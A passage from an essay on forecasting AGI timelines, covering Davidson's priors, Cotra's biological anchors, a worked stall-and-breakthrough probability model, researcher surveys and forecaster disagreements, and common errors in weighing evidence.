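Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1970. Davidson's central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he counted growth in research work instead, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power. He averaged these approaches, with an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His most cautious and most aggressive inputs gave 5% and 35% for 2100. He calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his 8% for 2036 should fall to 4.6%.

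The long record of failure lowers the probability of AGI by less than sceptics tend to assume. If *X* is 300, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A forecaster who arrives at a much lower figure must have started out expecting AGI to take many centuries.

Davidson's prior deliberately leaves out everything people know about what AI can do. Raising its 4.6% probability of AGI by 2036 to 50% takes evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. AI that can finish a week's programming, and that did much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis alongside a mathematician, might well be evidence of that strength. Someone who thinks mathematics and programming are unusually easy for machines can give this evidence less weight by using a smaller ratio.

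### A prior from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used more information to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, and then how much computing power it would take to train a neural network that does as much. She reduced that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, projected how much computing power developers could afford, and looked for the year when that would be enough.

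Nobody knew the true requirement, so she averaged over several guesses, which she called anchors. Some assumed that a brain-sized network had to learn from tasks lasting seconds, while others assumed the tasks lasted far longer. Another used the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. As Epoch AI explains, she reserved 10% of the probability for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The median date fell in the 2050s, with about an 80% chance by 2100. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* points out that essentially every angle in the report gave a high probability for this century.

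The median now looks about twenty years too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, the odd anchors did little harm, because keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The main error was in the rate of algorithmic improvement. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, based mostly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, but the rate turned out to be about 200%. She had written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

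With the smaller errors included, Cotra had expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup> takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 years at the second. A tenfold error in the amount of computation AGI needs would move the forecast date by less than two years. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating that amount was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can check her estimate until someone has built AGI and counted the operations it took.

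Cotra and Davidson have both since moved their forecasts earlier. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI's contribution to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got a median of 2030. Moving the median from 2053 to 2030 greatly changes a ten-year forecast, but it can raise a hundred-year forecast only slightly, because that probability was already high.

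### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are round numbers chosen to show how the calculation works, so the results are not a forecast.

Suppose that present methods stall below the threshold, and let *h* be the chance in any one year that someone finds a method that gets past the stall. The chance that this happens within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If there is also a 20% chance that the obstacle is permanent, this probability is multiplied by 0.8.

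| *h* | 10 years | 100 years | 10 years, with 20% permanent | 100 years, with 20% permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 8% | 51% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 15% | 69% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 32% | 80% |

The last column cannot exceed 80%, however large *h* is and however long the forecast runs. Over ten years, the permanent obstacle matters much less than *h*.

A full forecast also needs the cases in which present methods don't stall, and those in which people stop developing AI. Say there is a 10% chance that war, law or deliberate choice stops development early on and keeps it stopped. If that doesn't happen, there is a 50% chance that present methods cross the threshold within ten years. Otherwise they stall, with a 20% chance that the obstacle is permanent and an *h* of 2% if it isn't. The probabilities are then:

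by 2036: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.183) = 52%

by 2126: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.867) = 76%

The next table makes each input more pessimistic in turn.

| Change | By 2036 | By 2126 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 76% |
| Chance of a stall: 90% instead of 50% | 21% | 65% |
| Chance that the obstacle is permanent: 50% instead of 20% | 49% | 65% |
| *h*: 0.5% instead of 2% | 47% | 59% |
| Chance that people stop development: 30% instead of 10% | 40% | 59% |
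| All four | 9% | 19% |

The argument that data is running out is mainly a reason to expect a stall. Someone who finds it convincing might put the probability of a stall at 90%. This cuts the ten-year forecast by more than half but lowers the hundred-year forecast by only 11 percentage points, because a century leaves time to find a way past the stall.

Raising the chance of a permanent obstacle instead takes the same 11 points off the hundred-year forecast and hardly changes the ten-year one. Doubt that any machine can be creative is a reason to raise this chance, since neither new data nor a better algorithm would help. A shortage of text isn't, because a method that learns from less text would end it. People who doubt only that language models can be creative should raise the chance of a stall, and perhaps lower *h*. Either way, the adjustment should be modest for the threshold used here,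 since most paid cognitive work doesn't require founding a new science.

A sceptic can get the hundred-year probability below 20% only by being pessimistic about all four inputs at once, and needs a separate argument for each.

### When *h* isn't constant

The high figures for a century assume a constant *h*, which means that a stall that reaches its thirtieth year is as likely to end that year as it was in its first. This may well be false, because a long stall is evidence that the problem is hard. Neural networks went through a long stall. Frank Rosenblatt built an early version in the late 1950s, but most of the field took them seriously only after 2012.

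Suppose a forecaster thinks *h* is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%. The chance of success within a century is then 59%, the average of 18% for the lower value and 99% for the higher. Using the average *h* of 2.6% instead would wrongly give 93%. Over ten years the two methods differ little (21% and 23%). If the stall lasts thirty years, the forecaster should then be 81% confident that *h* is 0.2%.

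Davidson's prior accounts for this kind of learning from failure, and it gives much lower values than the example. With *X* at 300, the yearly chance is now about 0.27% and falls slightly every year, which is how he gets figures like 21% for a century. Anyone who uses an *h* of 2% is claiming that AI research today is several times as likely to succeed in a given year as its whole history suggests.

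There are reasons to believe that. Far more people and computers are at work now than in most of those seventy years, which is why Davidson's figures rose when he counted effort instead of time. Astral Codex Ten recounts a related argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made against Cotra's report. He argued that if existing methods were going to succeed only in the 2050s, people would search hard for better ones and would probably find them before then. A reader commenting on the blog likewise expects AI companies to search for new methods if scaling ever runs out. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn from much less data, but that optimists such as Davidson expect them soon.

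However, a stall might also scare off investors and so lower *h* just when it matters. Carlini raises the possibility that RL was one of a few remaining tricks and that each new one will be harder to find than the last. Ge and colleagues reduce the question to whether researchers will make another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave the answer to people who know the field better. Forecasters can't measure *h* from past progress, so they should use a wide range of values and average over the outcomes.

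### What forecasters say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents in autumn 2023. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when people could build machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. For a forecast to 2126, the task wording implies a probability well above 50%, while the occupation wording implies one only slightly above 50%.

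The answers also changed quickly. A year earlier, the answers to the same questions had been 2060 and 2164. In these surveys, people asked for the year matching a given probability also tended to give answers that implied earlier dates than people asked for the probability for a given year. The results, which predate reasoning models, are good evidence that researchers considered human-level AI a serious prospect within a century, but poor evidence for any particular date.

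The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The superforecasters' median probability for AGI was about 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. They also gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters thus greatly underestimated the pace of progress over three years, but even they thought AGI more likely than not by 2100. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, but most of the panel's questions concern the years up to 2040.

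The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

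An event that unlikely should change a forecaster's mind if it really happened. But METR's estimate was rough, and AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little further change. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, "AI 2027". They later revised that figure to about 75%.

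Before November's evidence came out, other people who follow the field closely gave much lower near-term figures. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 5% chance that AI would surpass top human experts that year. At the sceptical end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected 2045 or later in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast from April 2025. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes industry views on when superintelligence will arrive as ranging from 2028 to 25 years away, and even the later date is within the first quarter of a century-long forecast.

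### Where they disagree

One dispute is about data for practice rather than text. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things, usually because it doesn't exist. It also argues that simulations wouldn't solve the problem, partly because automated AI researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand.

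Davidson answers this sort of argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that a trained network transfers badly from one task to another. A network trained on chess, for example, is poor at Go. But the *learning algorithm* transfers well, and the same one mastered both games. AI that became very good at AI research could therefore invent an algorithm that learns a job from about as much data as a person needs. He expects data shortages to slow this down, partly because AI that surpasses the best human examples will have to produce better ones from scratch. If shortages make every step take 50% longer, but each step is still 20% shorter than the one before, a sequence that would have taken five years takes seven and a half.

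Davidson concedes that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research, the step that matters most for 2036. If the sceptics are right about practice, companies can still collect the data by putting AI to work, job by job. Collecting it this way could easily take decades, but that isn't a reason to expect failure over a century.

Forecasters are less divided over creativity than one might expect, because most ask about existing jobs or AI research, where reliable competence is enough for much of the work. Creativity matters more to Wiblin, who lists original insight among the abilities that current methods may be unable to train.

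The remaining dispute is about how quickly AI can take over real work. Erdil and Besiroglu stress that AI needs complementary innovations in the rest of the economy before it can transform anything. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where Andon Labs put an AI in charge. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Slow adoption like this moves the forecast dates for AI's effects back by years. It matters less for forecasts of what AI can do, which is another reason to define the threshold precisely before comparing forecasts.

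### Errors in weighing the evidence

Forecasters often count one argument several times. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that AI will cross the threshold by 2036, then reads that good text is scarce, that gains from pretraining shrank, and that the largest disclosed datasets have stopped growing. Halving the odds for each finding gives 1:8, or 11%. If all three are signs of the same shortage, halving the odds once gives 1:2, or 33%. The same mistake can occur in the worked example. A forecaster who uses the shortage of text both to raise the chance of a stall to 90% and to cut *h* to 0.5% gets 35% for 2126 instead of 65%. Cutting *h* requires a separate reason to think that new methods will be hard to find.

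Optimists do this too. Lifland and colleagues support their forecast with several simple extrapolations, most of which point to 2027 or 2028. Several of those rely on evidence about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement supports the forecast much less than agreement among independent methods would.

Another error is to treat "it must flatten eventually" as evidence about when AI progress will flatten. Every case in the worked example allows for progress to flatten eventually, including the cases in which it flattens far above human ability, so the statement gives no reason to shift probability from one case to another. A quantitative account of what causes the flattening would help. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, whose peak people can forecast if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it.

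The opposite error is to treat failed predictions of a plateau as proof that there is no limit. These failures are evidence about how likely a stall is to begin in a given year. They give almost no evidence about whether a permanent obstacle lies further on, because the predictions would have failed even if there were an obstacle just below the threshold.
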